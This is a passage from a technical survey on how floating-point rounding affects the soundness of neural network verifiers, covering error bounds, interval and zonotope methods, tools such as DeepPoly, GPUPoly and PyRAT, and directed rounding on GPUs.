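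The factor of 10 assumes that all 100 inherited errors have the worst possible size and sign. Murray instead bounds the length of the whole error vector, which a layer can multiply by little more than its operator norm. For a 100-by-100 matrix whose weights are 0.1 or −0.1 at random, that norm is about 2. The new rounding errors still depend on the weights' absolute values, so the bound still grows with width. Murray measured the effect on HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 inputs, using networks with five hidden layers. Allowing for rounding lowered the certified rate by 0.42 percentage points at a width of 128 neurons and by 5.93 points at 1,024. With float64 measurements, the reduction was at most 1.4 points.

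### Sums in low precision

In bfloat16, u is 2^-8, so nu reaches 1 at n = 256 and γ_n is undefined. The expression (1 + u)^n − 1 equals 1.71 there, but an error of 171% of the terms' total size could give the sum any value, including one with the wrong sign. This form of the bound becomes vacuous at 178 terms, where it first exceeds 1.

The bound is very loose for some sums. For example, adding 256 ones in bfloat16 gives exactly 256. But 257 rounds back to 256, so a program that adds 512 ones from left to right also gets 256, half the right answer.

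Most accelerators avoid this by storing numbers in low precision and adding them in higher precision. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 binary digits, so float32 holds it exactly. If the hardware also rounds every float32 addition correctly, adding 256 products introduces an error of at most 0.0015% of the sum of their absolute values. Rounding the result back to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, which is usually the larger error. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic on Modern Computing Units* (2024) derives error bounds for tensor cores, the matrix units in Nvidia's processors, which work this way.

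Some processors do save time by adding in low precision. El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference guided by componentwise forward error analysis*, studied networks that add in an 8-bit format with u = 2^-4. With 784 inputs, nu is 49, so a worst-case bound is useless as a guarantee. They use error analysis to decide which sums to repeat in float16. To first order, a neuron's relative error is

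The relative rounding error in a layer's output can be bounded using the error in the previous layer. The new error in the sum is added to the largest relative error in the previous layer, and the result is multiplied by the condition numbers of the sum and the activation. Adding the error in computing the activation gives the bound.

The method computes each layer in 8 bits, estimates the condition numbers from the result, and repeats the most sensitive sums in higher precision. In ReLU networks with up to eight layers, repeating fewer than a quarter of the sums was enough to match the test accuracy of float16. More than three quarters of the neurons output zero, and the method leaves those in 8 bits.

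This analysis misses a case that matters for verification, where rounding turns a negative sum positive. ReLU then outputs a positive number instead of zero, and the relative error is infinite. A bound on the absolute error, like the one in the worked example, avoids this problem.

### Probabilistic bounds

Worst-case bounds assume that every rounding error pushes the same way. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) instead treats the errors as independent random variables with mean zero. Such errors partly cancel, so the factor nu shrinks to about λ√n u. The constant λ sets the confidence, since the bound on a single θ fails with probability at most 2exp(−λ²/2). Later work, such as *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024), tightens the bound by using more information about the errors'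 distribution.

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) extended deterministic and probabilistic rounding error bounds to neural networks in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*. They bound the backward error, which is the smallest relative change to the weights and input that would make the computed output exactly right. Multiplying the backward error by the network's condition number gives an approximate bound on the error in the output.

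One of their test networks has layers of 784, 500, 500, 500 and 10 neurons, with about 897,000 weights. Their theorem adds up the failure probabilities for all the weights. To keep the total below 0.001, λ must be about 6.5, which gives 183u for the first layer instead of 784u, an improvement of only about fourfold. Their experiments used λ = 1, for which the theorem gives no guarantee, because the term for a single weight, 2exp(−1/2), is already above 1. The probabilistic curves in their plots therefore describe typical errors.

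If the weights also behave like independent draws with mean zero, as Beuzeville and colleagues observed in several trained networks, the bound no longer grows with n. The factor becomes about 2.5u, plus a term for the activation function. The 2.5 assumes that no weight is more than two standard deviations from zero, although about 5% of normally distributed values are. On ten Fashion MNIST images, this bound was much closer to the measured errors than the other bounds were.

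A probabilistic bound can help an engineer choose a number format, but it normally can't support a certificate. The bound treats rounding errors as random, but ordinary rounding is deterministic, and a certificate has to cover inputs that an attacker chose because their errors add up instead of cancelling. The assumption of randomness fails badly for the sum of 512 ones, where every error after the first 256 terms is −1.

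Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with the nearer number more likely, is an exception. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that its errors have mean zero whatever the earlier errors were. An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers in advance can't make the errors accumulate in one direction.

### Tools that analyse a program automatically

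General-purpose tools such as Daisy and FPTaylor take a formula and a range for each input and return a guaranteed error bound. Daisy can use affine arithmetic, which represents values the same way as the zonotopes in the first section. FPTaylor treats the result as a function of all the rounding errors δ, takes its first-order Taylor expansion, and adds a rigorous bound on the remainder.

For a sum of two products, w1x1 + w2x2, the Taylor method gives about

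u(|w1x1| + |w2x2| + |w1x1 + w2x2|).

If the products are 1 and −1, the Taylor bound is 2u, while the γ_2 bound is about 4u. The Taylor bound is smaller because it accounts for the last addition giving zero, which needs no rounding. But these tools are designed for short numerical formulas, and a single layer can contain hundreds of thousands of operations.

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis for Fast and Rigorous Deep Learning* (Lauter and Volkova, 2020) presents a similar tool for networks. For every number in the program, it tracks a range, an absolute error bound and a relative error bound. It needs both bounds because the relative error can become infinite after an addition, and the absolute error after a division. The tool also labels copies of the same variable. Otherwise, if x lies in [−1, 1], it would bound x − x by [−2, 2] instead of zero.

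Lauter and Volkova's tool took 12 seconds per class for a digit classifier with 0.7 million parameters and bounded its absolute error by 2.2u. For MobileNet, an ImageNet classifier that they put at 27 million parameters, the bound was 44.8u and the analysis took 4.2 hours per class, so all 1,000 classes would take almost six months. They concluded that a precision of 8 binary digits, as in bfloat16, preserves the predicted class if its probability is at least 0.6.

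This seems to conflict with the vacuous bounds for long bfloat16 sums. The likely explanation is that Lauter and Volkova bound errors in the final probabilities, which barely change when one class is far ahead. They also analysed only one representative input per class, so errors could be larger on a less clear-cut image.

### Activation functions, softmax and normalisation

Functions such as tanh add an error that depends on the library. Beuzeville and colleagues assume a relative error of at most ℓu and find experimentally that ℓ = 2 for tanh in their software. A float32 function of one variable has about 4.3 billion inputs, so a program can check such a constant by testing every input.

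The effect of the activation error depends on whether the analysis bounds backward or forward error. At an input of 5, tanh is almost flat, so only a large change to the input could reproduce a small error in the output. In the backward bound, the activation error there is therefore equivalent to about 2,200 extra operations. In a forward bound, it adds only 2u to the absolute error, and tanh shrinks any error already in its input.

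Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing e^s for each score s by the sum of these exponentials over all scores. If every score is within δ of its real value, the numerator and denominator can each be wrong by a factor of at most e^δ, so a probability can be wrong by a factor of at most e^(2δ), however many classes there are. Lauter and Volkova use a looser limit, a relative error of 5.5δ. With a top probability of 0.6, their limit guarantees that the top class stays the same if each score's error is below 0.0165. Comparing the scores directly raises this threshold to about 0.2, because the top score leads every other score by at least ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and errors in two scores can close that gap only if they average at least half of it.

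Transformers, the networks behind language models, also use softmax internally to weight the words in a text, so the probabilities themselves matter there. Rounding a score near 50 to float16 can change it by up to 0.0156, which can make a probability wrong by up to 3.2%. In bfloat16, the score can change by up to 0.125 and the probability by up to 28%. Computing the softmax adds further error. The terms in its sum are all positive, so they can't cancel, but there may be thousands of them, and a worst-case bound on this error still grows with the length of the text.

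Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales a group of values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the values are near 100 and their standard deviation is 0.1, storing them in float16 can introduce errors of 0.03. Dividing by 0.1 increases those errors to 0.3, in outputs whose standard deviation is 1. Murray's theorem does not yet cover normalisation performed as a separate step.

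Libraries often compute such sensitive steps in higher precision without the user asking. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) cites a study that found more floating-point errors in TensorFlow's operators than in PyTorch's when the code omits the conversion to higher precision. An error bound for softmax or normalisation therefore has to specify the implementation.

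### How loose the bounds are

The clearest measurements for transformers come from *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for customers to detect a cloud provider that secretly runs a cheaper model. An honest provider's results also differ slightly between processors, so the method needs a tolerance. *TAO* computes worst-case float32 bounds for each operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax, and compares them with the differences observed across four types of graphics processor. For transformers, the bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the observed differences.

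| Analysis | Largest network | Bound compared with observed error |
|---|---|---|
| Lauter and Volkova | MobileNet, 27 million parameters | No comparison |
| Beuzeville and colleagues | About 897,000 weights | Shown only in plots |
| El Arar and colleagues | Eight layers, up to 784 neurons wide | No comparison |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters | 100 to 1,000 times larger, per operator |

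The ratio applies to one operator at a time. Yao and colleagues chose not to carry worst-case errors through a whole network, where they would compound. Even for single operators, the worst-case bounds were loose enough that up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B changed the result without detection when the check relied only on those bounds. Limits based on observed errors stopped every attack the researchers tried, but these limits are measured and not guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

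Chen's tool estimates the error for a particular input. By default, it computes three versions of each result, rounding up or down at random, and counts the digits on which they agree. Results of 1.0001, 1.0002 and 1.0003, for example, give about 3.6 reliable decimal digits at 95% confidence. The tool can't randomise the rounding inside a library's matrix multiplication, so it perturbs the inputs instead. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (2026) also adds random rounding to PyTorch, but according to Chen it runs only on CPUs. These estimates can reveal an unstable layer that would be hard to find among the many false alarms from a loose bound, but three results can agree by chance and still be wrong.

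## How is bound propagation made safe against rounding?

A bound-propagation tool can allow for rounding at every step by moving each computed lower bound down and each upper bound up. This is easy for intervals but harder for the linear bounds and zonotopes that most tools use. Alternatively, a user can allow for rounding after verification by subtracting an error bound from the margin.

### Intervals with directed rounding

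If ↓ means rounding down and ↑ means rounding up, the rules of interval arithmetic become

[a, b] + [c, d] = [↓(a + c), ↑(b + d)]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [↓min(ac, ad, bc, bd), ↑max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

ReLU needs no rounding. Multiplying an interval by a weight takes only two products, because the weight's sign determines which end of the interval gives the lower bound. If the floating-point format can't represent a constant exactly, the verifier replaces it with a short interval that contains it.

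Consider a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits, and a neuron

h = ReLU(1.01x1 + 1.01x2 − 2.07),

with x1 in [1.00, 1.02] and x2 in [1.00, 1.03]. The neuron's input is largest when x1 is 1.02 and x2 is 1.03:

| Step | Exact | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 × 1.02 | 1.0302 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 1.01 × 1.03 | 1.0403 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sum of the products | 2.0705 | 2.07 | 2.09 |
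| Sum − 2.07 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.02 |

A verifier that rounds to nearest wrongly treats the neuron as always off. If the margin is 0.02 − 100h, it then computes a minimum of 0.02 and reports a proof of robustness, although the real margin falls to −0.03. With directed rounding, the verifier bounds h by [0, 0.02] and the margin from below by −1.98, which is very loose but does not lead to a false proof.

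The interval [0, 0.02] also contains the output of a three-digit program that adds in the same order, since that program returns 0 at this input. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a bound rounded down can't be above the program's result. This guarantee fails if the verifier is more precise than the program. A verifier with five digits would compute exactly 0.0005 at this input and exclude the program's output of 0.

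There are two common ways to get directed rounding. IEEE 754 defines modes that round up and down, and *Learn and Verify* (2026) lists several libraries that use them for interval arithmetic, including C-XSC and MPFI. A program can also round to nearest and then move each bound outwards to the next representable number. In the example, 1.0302 rounds to 1.03, so the interval becomes [1.02, 1.04]. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which verifies stability conditions for dynamical systems, uses this second method for each double-precision operation. For functions such as the exponential, it relies on a library that guarantees the direction of rounding. Verification fails if there is an overflow or an invalid operation. The verifier may use ordinary arithmetic to reject a candidate but never to accept one, so an error there can't cause a false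 proof.

### Why linear bounds are harder

A linear bound is a formula, and no single direction of rounding is safe for its coefficients. Suppose the input a of a ReLU lies in [−3, 1.5]. The line a/3 + 1 joins the two ends of the curve, so it is an upper bound on the output. But three digits can't represent 1/3:

- If the verifier rounds the slope down to 0.333, the line reaches only 1.4995 at a = 1.5, where the true output is 1.5.
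- If it rounds the slope up to 0.334, the line falls to −0.002 at a = −3, where the true output is 0.

The safe direction depends on the sign of a, which may be positive or negative.

Another problem is that tools using linear bounds substitute one formula into another and collect terms, which, like merging layers, is valid only in real arithmetic. If one layer adds 100 to x and the next subtracts 100, substitution gives x, but at x = 0.4 a program that keeps three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100 and outputs 0.

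### Miné's method

In 2004, Miné, in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, solved both problems by replacing each floating-point operation with a real-number formula that contains every possible rounded result. The formula has intervals as coefficients:

f = [a0, b0] + [a1, b1]x1 + … + [an, bn]xn.

If f and g are two such formulas, the sum that a program computes lies in

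f + g + E(f) + E(g) + [−m, m].

Here m is the smallest positive number in the program's format, which covers underflow. E(f) covers the relative rounding error and has the same form as f, but it replaces each coefficient [ai, bi] with

2u × max(|ai|, |bi|) × [−1, 1].

The factor is 2u because directed rounding can introduce an error of that size, so the formula holds in every rounding mode. Similarly, multiplying f by a constant w gives a result in wf + wE(f) + [−m, m].

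After this step, every formula describes real numbers, so the verifier can use ordinary algebra. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes the step as replacing a deterministic floating-point program with a nondeterministic one over the reals.

Applying the method to the two layers above shows what it costs. For three decimal digits, 2u is 0.01. Ignoring underflow, the bounds are

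after adding 100: [0.99, 1.01]x + [99, 101]

after subtracting 100: [0.9799, 1.0201]x + [−3.01, 3.01].

At x = 0.4, the final formula gives about [−2.62, 3.42], which contains both the real result, 0.4, and the program's result, 0. This range is much wider than the [0, 1] that directed interval arithmetic gives, because the error terms depend on the sizes of the numbers being added, not the size of the result. The subtraction here is exact, but the method still allows an error of about 2 for it. Miné therefore computes both ranges and keeps their intersection.

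Miné's method gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic when a variable appears more than once. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − 0.25x in [−0.25, 1]. Miné's method simplifies the expression to about 0.75x, which lies in [0, 0.75] apart from a tiny rounding allowance.

The verifier can also use any number format for its own coefficients, as long as it rounds them outwards. A double-precision verifier can therefore analyze a single-precision program if the error terms use the u and m of single precision. If a coefficient overflows, the verifier falls back on interval arithmetic.

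Miné developed the method to prove that flight software never overflows or divides by zero. On a program with 132,000 lines, analysis with plain intervals produced 922 alarms in 1,623 seconds. Adding the formulas reduced the alarms to 825 but increased the time to 4,001 seconds. Adding two more techniques, which track relations between variables and the behaviour of digital filters, left 6 alarms, and the whole analysis took 4,541 seconds. Better bounds can therefore save much of the time they take to compute, although this program had a large loop that needed repeated analysis, and most neural networks have no such loop.

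### Zonotopes in DeepZ

DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented in 2018, applies Miné's method to zonotopes. It writes each neuron as

[α0, β0] + [α1, β1]e1 + … + [αk, βk]ek,

where each noise term e lies between −1 and 1. DeepZ rounds the lower end of every coefficient down and the upper end up, then adds Miné's error terms. These terms widen the existing coefficients, so rounding alone does not create new noise terms.

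A ReLU that may be on or off does need a new noise term, as in exact arithmetic. If the neuron's input a lies in [L, U], with L negative and U positive, its output is

[λ]a + [μ] + [μ]e_new, with λ = U / (U − L) and μ = −UL / (2(U − L)).

The square brackets stand for the interval between the value rounded down and the value rounded up. For the ReLU on [−3, 1.5], λ is 1/3 and μ is 0.5, so the formula becomes

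[0.333, 0.334]a + 0.5 + 0.5e_new.

At a = 1.5 this allows outputs up to 1.501, and at a = −3 it allows outputs up to 0.001. Both ranges contain the true output, because the slope's interval includes the exact value of 1/3. The verifier no longer has to choose whether to round the slope up or down.

Running time grows with the number of noise terms, so larger perturbations, which leave more neurons undecided, take longer to analyse.

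### Linear bounds in DeepPoly

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which keeps one lower and one upper linear bound for each neuron, together with a numerical range. The bounds have interval coefficients. When a ReLU's input could be negative or positive, the lower bound is either 0 or the input itself, and neither needs rounding. The upper bound is the line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph over the input range, and DeepPoly computes its slope and intercept in interval arithmetic.

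To find the lowest value of a neuron, DeepPoly starts with the neuron's formula and substitutes backwards through the network. It replaces each earlier neuron with that neuron's lower bound if its coefficient is positive, or its upper bound if the coefficient is negative, and repeats this until it can compute a number. If an earlier neuron's coefficient is an interval that contains zero, the coefficient has no definite sign, so DeepPoly uses that neuron's numerical range instead of its formula.

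For example, suppose the margin is a/3 + 2 − h, where h is the ReLU of a and a lies in [−3, 1.5]. In exact arithmetic, substituting the upper bound h ≤ a/3 + 1 cancels a and leaves a margin of at least 1. With three digits, the verifier gets

[0.333, 0.334]a + 2 − [0.333, 0.334]a − 1 = [−0.001, 0.001]a + 1.

The sign of the coefficient is now unknown, so DeepPoly uses the range of a. The product is at least −0.003, so the margin is at least 0.997. This loosens the bound much less than giving up linear bounds would, since plain interval arithmetic would give −0.51.

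Curved activation functions need an extra check. DeepPoly bounds the sigmoid and tanh with straight lines, and rounding the slope can make a line cross the curve it should stay above. According to Singh and colleagues, this happens often when the perturbation is small. DeepPoly detects these cases and returns a plain interval instead.

Singh and colleagues prove that DeepPoly's bounds are sound in real arithmetic, then describe the changes for floating point without a separate proof. Their floating-point formulas round the coefficients outwards but omit Miné's error terms. With these formulas alone, the layers that add and subtract 100 would cancel and leave x, which misses the three-digit program's output. However, Szász and colleagues report that the code for both DeepZ and DeepPoly does add the error terms.

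### The measured cost

Singh and colleagues did not time either tool with the rounding safeguards switched off. The closest comparison is with Fast-Lin, a linear-bound tool that ignores rounding. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved the same share of robustness properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. The two methods are equally precise for such networks in exact arithmetic, so the safeguards had no visible effect on precision. The speed difference is weaker evidence of how much the safeguards slow DeepZ, because the tools use different algorithms.

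The safeguards did not prevent either tool from handling larger networks. These convolutional networks had training designed to make them easier to verify:

| Network | Largest change per pixel | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden neurons | 0.1 | 97%, 5 s | 97%, 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden neurons | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 hidden neurons | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s |
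| CIFAR10, 62,464 hidden neurons | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

Each entry gives the share of properties proved and the average time. DeepPoly is slower here mainly because zonotopes benefit more from the many zero weights in a convolution. DeepPoly was up to seven times faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks.

All of these runs used CPUs. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre, Müller and colleagues had to write their own GPU functions to keep DeepPoly's protection against rounding errors.

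### What the tools claim

"Sound under floating-point arithmetic" can mean sound for the real-valued network (theoretical soundness) or for the deployed one (practical soundness). The claims for DeepZ and DeepPoly go beyond theoretical soundness. Singh and colleagues say that DeepZ accounts for different rounding modes and for floating-point operations not being associative, and they define DeepPoly's bounds as sets of floating-point values.

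Whether the bounds are sound in practice depends on which floating-point format the error terms assume. Szász and colleagues built an MNIST classifier with a hidden neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. In single precision, the neuron triggers a backdoor that cuts the classifier's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. DeepPoly and DeepZ, running in double precision, still certified 96% and 94% of the test images, the same as without the backdoor. Error terms for single precision would have widened the neuron's range to about [−5, 7], which includes 0, so the tools probably used error terms for double precision. Szász and colleagues also dispute whether the bounds cover every order of summation.

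DeepZ and DeepPoly are part of a larger program, ERAN. Its developers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab describe ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed-integer solver that its RefineZono and RefinePoly methods use. This exception fits the false certificates from RefinePoly described earlier.

Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) make a narrower claim for PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, they define the network by its real-valued function and promise soundness for that function. For each operation, PyRAT computes two floating-point numbers with the exact real-number result between them. This sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to make the analysis faster. They therefore need to know which mode produced a result to tell whether the guarantee applies.

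PyRAT's developers also describe it more broadly in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), as sound with respect to floating-point computation when it runs on a CPU. Lemesle and colleagues' definition is more precise and does not guarantee soundness for a deployed program.

Most of the other leading tools do not claim floating-point soundness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces each team's description of its own tool. Among the top six, only the description of PyRAT (third) mentions floating-point soundness; the other five tools are α,β-CROWN (first), NeuralSAT (second), CORA (fourth), NNV (fifth) and nnenum (sixth).

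Szász and colleagues also looked at how several tools handle rounding in their code:

| Tool | Claim about rounding | How the tool handles rounding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ, DeepPoly | Sound under floating-point arithmetic | Interval coefficients and Miné's error terms |
| RefineZono, RefinePoly | The same, except for the solver | Start from DeepZ or DeepPoly bounds, then call a solver |
| PyRAT | Sound for the real-valued network in its CPU mode | Rounds every operation outwards |
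| α,β-CROWN | None in its 2025 description | Ignores rounding errors |
| NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum | None in their 2025 descriptions | Not examined by Szász and colleagues |

Two other verifiers protect only partly against rounding errors. MN-BaB, which extends DeepPoly with branch and bound, uses single numbers rather than intervals as coefficients. It adds a small constant in some cases, but like the fixed constant in ReluVal, this does not guarantee soundness. MIPVerify rounds its first interval bounds outwards, but the solver that then tightens them has no such protection.

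## What does directed rounding cost on a GPU?

Four of the top five tools in the 2025 verification competition ran on machines with graphics processors (GPUs), according to Kaulen and colleagues. The exception was PyRAT, whose sound mode works only on CPUs. The software libraries that most verifiers use make directed rounding difficult on GPUs, even though NVIDIA's hardware handles it more easily than most CPUs do.

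### Rounding control in hardware

A typical CPU has a rounding mode that applies to every operation until the program changes it. To add two intervals, a program switches to rounding down, adds the lower ends, switches to rounding up and adds the upper ends. Each switch can force the processor to clear out instructions it has already started. Revol and Théveny (2013), in *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations*, put the slowdown on such processors at 10 to 100 times. Compilers can also interfere. If a program divides a by b once in each mode, the compiler may treat the two divisions as identical, keep only one and use its result for both bounds.

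Each instruction on NVIDIA's GPUs specifies its own rounding, with no global rounding mode, so a program can round one addition down and the next one up without switching anything. In CUDA, the company's platform for programming GPUs, the function `__dadd_rd` adds two double-precision numbers and rounds down, and `__dadd_ru` rounds up. NVIDIA lists similar functions for multiplication, division and square roots. However, the GPU doesn't record overflows, so a program has to check for infinite values itself.

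### Libraries that round to nearest

Each GPU instruction fixes its own rounding, so a verifier that calls a library gets whatever rounding the library's developers chose. Tsao and Talbot note that PyTorch gives users no control over rounding, which is why PyRAT loses its soundness guarantee on a GPU. α,β-CROWN also runs its bound propagation on PyTorch.

On CPUs, most programs multiply matrices through the standard routines called BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms). A program can set the CPU's rounding mode before calling them, but Revol and Théveny knew of no BLAS library whose documentation guaranteed that the routines would use that mode. If the library splits the work between threads, the new mode may not apply in all of them.

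Even a library that applied the requested rounding mode could return a false bound. Strassen's method, a fast way to multiply matrices, computes differences such as x − z from earlier results. An upper bound on x − z requires rounding z down, but a library set to round up rounds everything up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, x is 2 and z is exactly 1.001. Rounding z up to 1.01 gives a difference of 0.99, which is below the true value of 0.999.

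### GPUPoly

A verifier can avoid these problems by using its own GPU code, as Serre and colleagues did in GPUPoly, their GPU version of DeepPoly. DeepPoly spends most of its time on back-substitution, which traces each linear bound back through the network.

GPUPoly does this step as a matrix multiplication. Each row of a matrix M holds one bound's coefficients on the neurons in some layer. Multiplying M by that layer's weight matrix rewrites all the bounds in terms of the previous layer. For a network with n layers of N neurons, the analysis takes on the order of n²N³ operations, because it repeats back-substitution from every layer.

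To reduce the work, GPUPoly stores and multiplies only the coefficients for the small patch of the previous layer that a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on. It also stops refining a neuron's bounds once they show that its ReLU is always on or always off.

To protect against rounding, GPUPoly uses interval coefficients and error terms, as DeepPoly does. According to Serre and colleagues, this doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations. They tested 16 networks on an NVIDIA V100, including these:

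| Network | Neurons | Training | Largest change per pixel | Images proved robust | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | Standard | 8/255 | 7,291 of 9,844 | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | Standard | 8/255 | 8,885 of 9,901 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR10, 18 layers | 558,000 | Against attacks | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
| CIFAR10, 18 layers | 558,000 | For verification | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 16.9 ms |
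| CIFAR10, 34 layers | 967,000 | For verification | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms |

The training method affects verification time far more than doubling the number of operations does. The two 18-layer networks have the same number of neurons, but one took over 20,000 times as long as the other. Training for verification leaves fewer neurons undecided, so GPUPoly can usually stop early.

Serre and colleagues did not time GPUPoly without its rounding safeguards, so the doubling is a count of operations, not a measured slowdown. On one CIFAR10 network with 230,000 neurons, the CPU version of DeepPoly, which has similar safeguards, took a median of 309 seconds and GPUPoly took 4.54 milliseconds. A GPU implementation of CROWN, which is as precise as DeepPoly but uses standard libraries without directed rounding, ran out of memory on most of the networks. GPUPoly therefore saved more memory on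 convolutions than its intervals added.

### Certificates lost to rounding

Wider intervals can also prevent a verifier from completing some proofs. Murray measured this effect by running GPUPoly in double and single precision on an NVIDIA A10.

GPUPoly rounds each product to the nearest floating-point number, then widens the result by one floating-point number in each direction. The size of that step depends on the precision of the analysis, so a single- or double-precision analysis accounts for rounding in a network of the same precision. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust.

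| Network | Double precision | Single precision | Mean time, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% | 104 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% | 231 ms |
| CIFAR10 | 41.26% | 0.02% | 195 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 0.00% | 163 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.00% | 631 ms |

In double precision, GPUPoly gave the same answer for every image whether or not it allowed for the network's rounding. In single precision, it proved almost nothing on four of the five networks, because its own rounding widened the intervals at every step of back-substitution.

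ERAN, the program that includes GPUPoly, always passes it double-precision numbers. Users therefore get the better results, but the guarantee is for a network running in float64, while most networks run in float32. Murray also modified GPUPoly to analyse in double precision but widen each product by the float32 rounding error. This version's result on CIFAR10 fell to 3.00%, as described earlier, but it still did better than the single-precision analysis on every network.

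### Ordinary multiplication with a wider result

A verifier can keep its usual matrix library if it widens each result by a proved error bound. This is easiest if it stores each interval as a midpoint and a radius, so that [0, 2] becomes 1 ± 1. Suppose the matrices M and R hold the midpoints and radii of the coefficients, and W holds the weights. In exact arithmetic, the product lies within

MW ± R|W|,

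where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In floating point, rounding can change each entry of MW by at most the corresponding entry of γ_n|M||W|, by the bound for a neuron's sum given earlier. Adding this to the radius gives

(R + γ_n|M|)|W|.

The verifier therefore needs two ordinary matrix products, one for the new midpoints and one for the new radii. The second product also has rounding error, but its terms are never negative, so multiplying the result by a number slightly above 1 covers that error, and a tiny extra allowance covers underflow. For sums of 1,000 products in double precision, the relative error bound γ_n is only about 1.1 × 10^-13.

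This method needs no directed rounding. The earlier conditions on the bound still apply, which rules out Strassen's method. Applying the bound also requires knowing which precision the library uses. Revol and Théveny recommend such error bounds wherever a program can't rely on directed rounding.

If the matrix library supports directed rounding, the calculation needs no separate error bound. *An a posteriori verification method for generalized real-symmetric eigenvalue problems* (Hoshi, Ogita and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas. Multiplying two matrices of exact numbers takes two products, one rounded down and one rounded up. Multiplying a matrix of exact numbers by a matrix of intervals takes a third product, for the radius.

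*Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* (Rump, 1999) showed how to multiply two matrices of intervals using only BLAS. The method takes four products, two for the midpoints and two for the radii. *Numerical Computations and Computer Assisted Proofs of Periodic Orbits* (2016) used it for matrices with about 5,000 rows and columns. The program sets the rounding mode only twice, regardless of matrix size, so it avoids nearly all the rounding-mode switches that slow down a CPU.

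| Method | What it multiplies | Matrix products | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplication, no guarantee | Numbers by numbers | 1 | To nearest |
| Error bound above | Intervals by numbers | 2 | To nearest |
| Hoshi and colleagues | Numbers by numbers | 2 | Directed |
| Hoshi and colleagues | Numbers by intervals | 3 | Directed |
| Rump | Intervals by intervals | 4 | Directed |

Computing with midpoints and radii can make the resulting interval wider than necessary. If two variables each lie in [0, 2], their product lies in [0, 4], but the method gives 1 ± 3, or [−2, 4]. The radius is 3 instead of 2, and Rump proved that this factor of 1.5 is the worst case. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* describes a method that reduces the factor to 1.18 but needs nine matrix products. The extra width doesn't arise when one of the matrices contains exact numbers,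 such as a network's weights, and it is negligible when the intervals are very narrow.

A later method multiplies two interval matrices using three matrix products. Its proof assumes that two of those products add their terms in the same order, and Revol and Théveny knew of no BLAS library that guaranteed this. They give a larger error bound that holds for any order.

### JET

GPUPoly computes bounds but does not search further when they are too loose. In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot presented JET, a constraint solver that combines directed rounding on a GPU with a search. JET represents the network as equations, adds the condition that the property fails, and gives every variable an interval. It then narrows the intervals by working forwards and backwards through the equations. If an interval becomes empty, no counterexample exists.

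In the two-neuron network from the first section, the margin is h1 − h2 − 0.5, with h1 in [0.7, 1.1] and h2 in [0, 0.3]. Interval propagation alone gave a lower bound of −0.1 and proved nothing. Now suppose that the margin is zero or less:

- h1 can be at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and h2 must be at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.
- Since h1 = x1 + x2 and x2 is at least 0.3, x1 can be at most 0.5.
- Since h2 is positive, it equals x1 − x2, so x1 must be at least 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.
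- This leaves only x1 = 0.5, and then x2 can only be 0.3.

The margin at that point is 0.1, which contradicts the assumption and proves the property. Directed rounding would widen each interval slightly, but by far too little to remove the contradiction.

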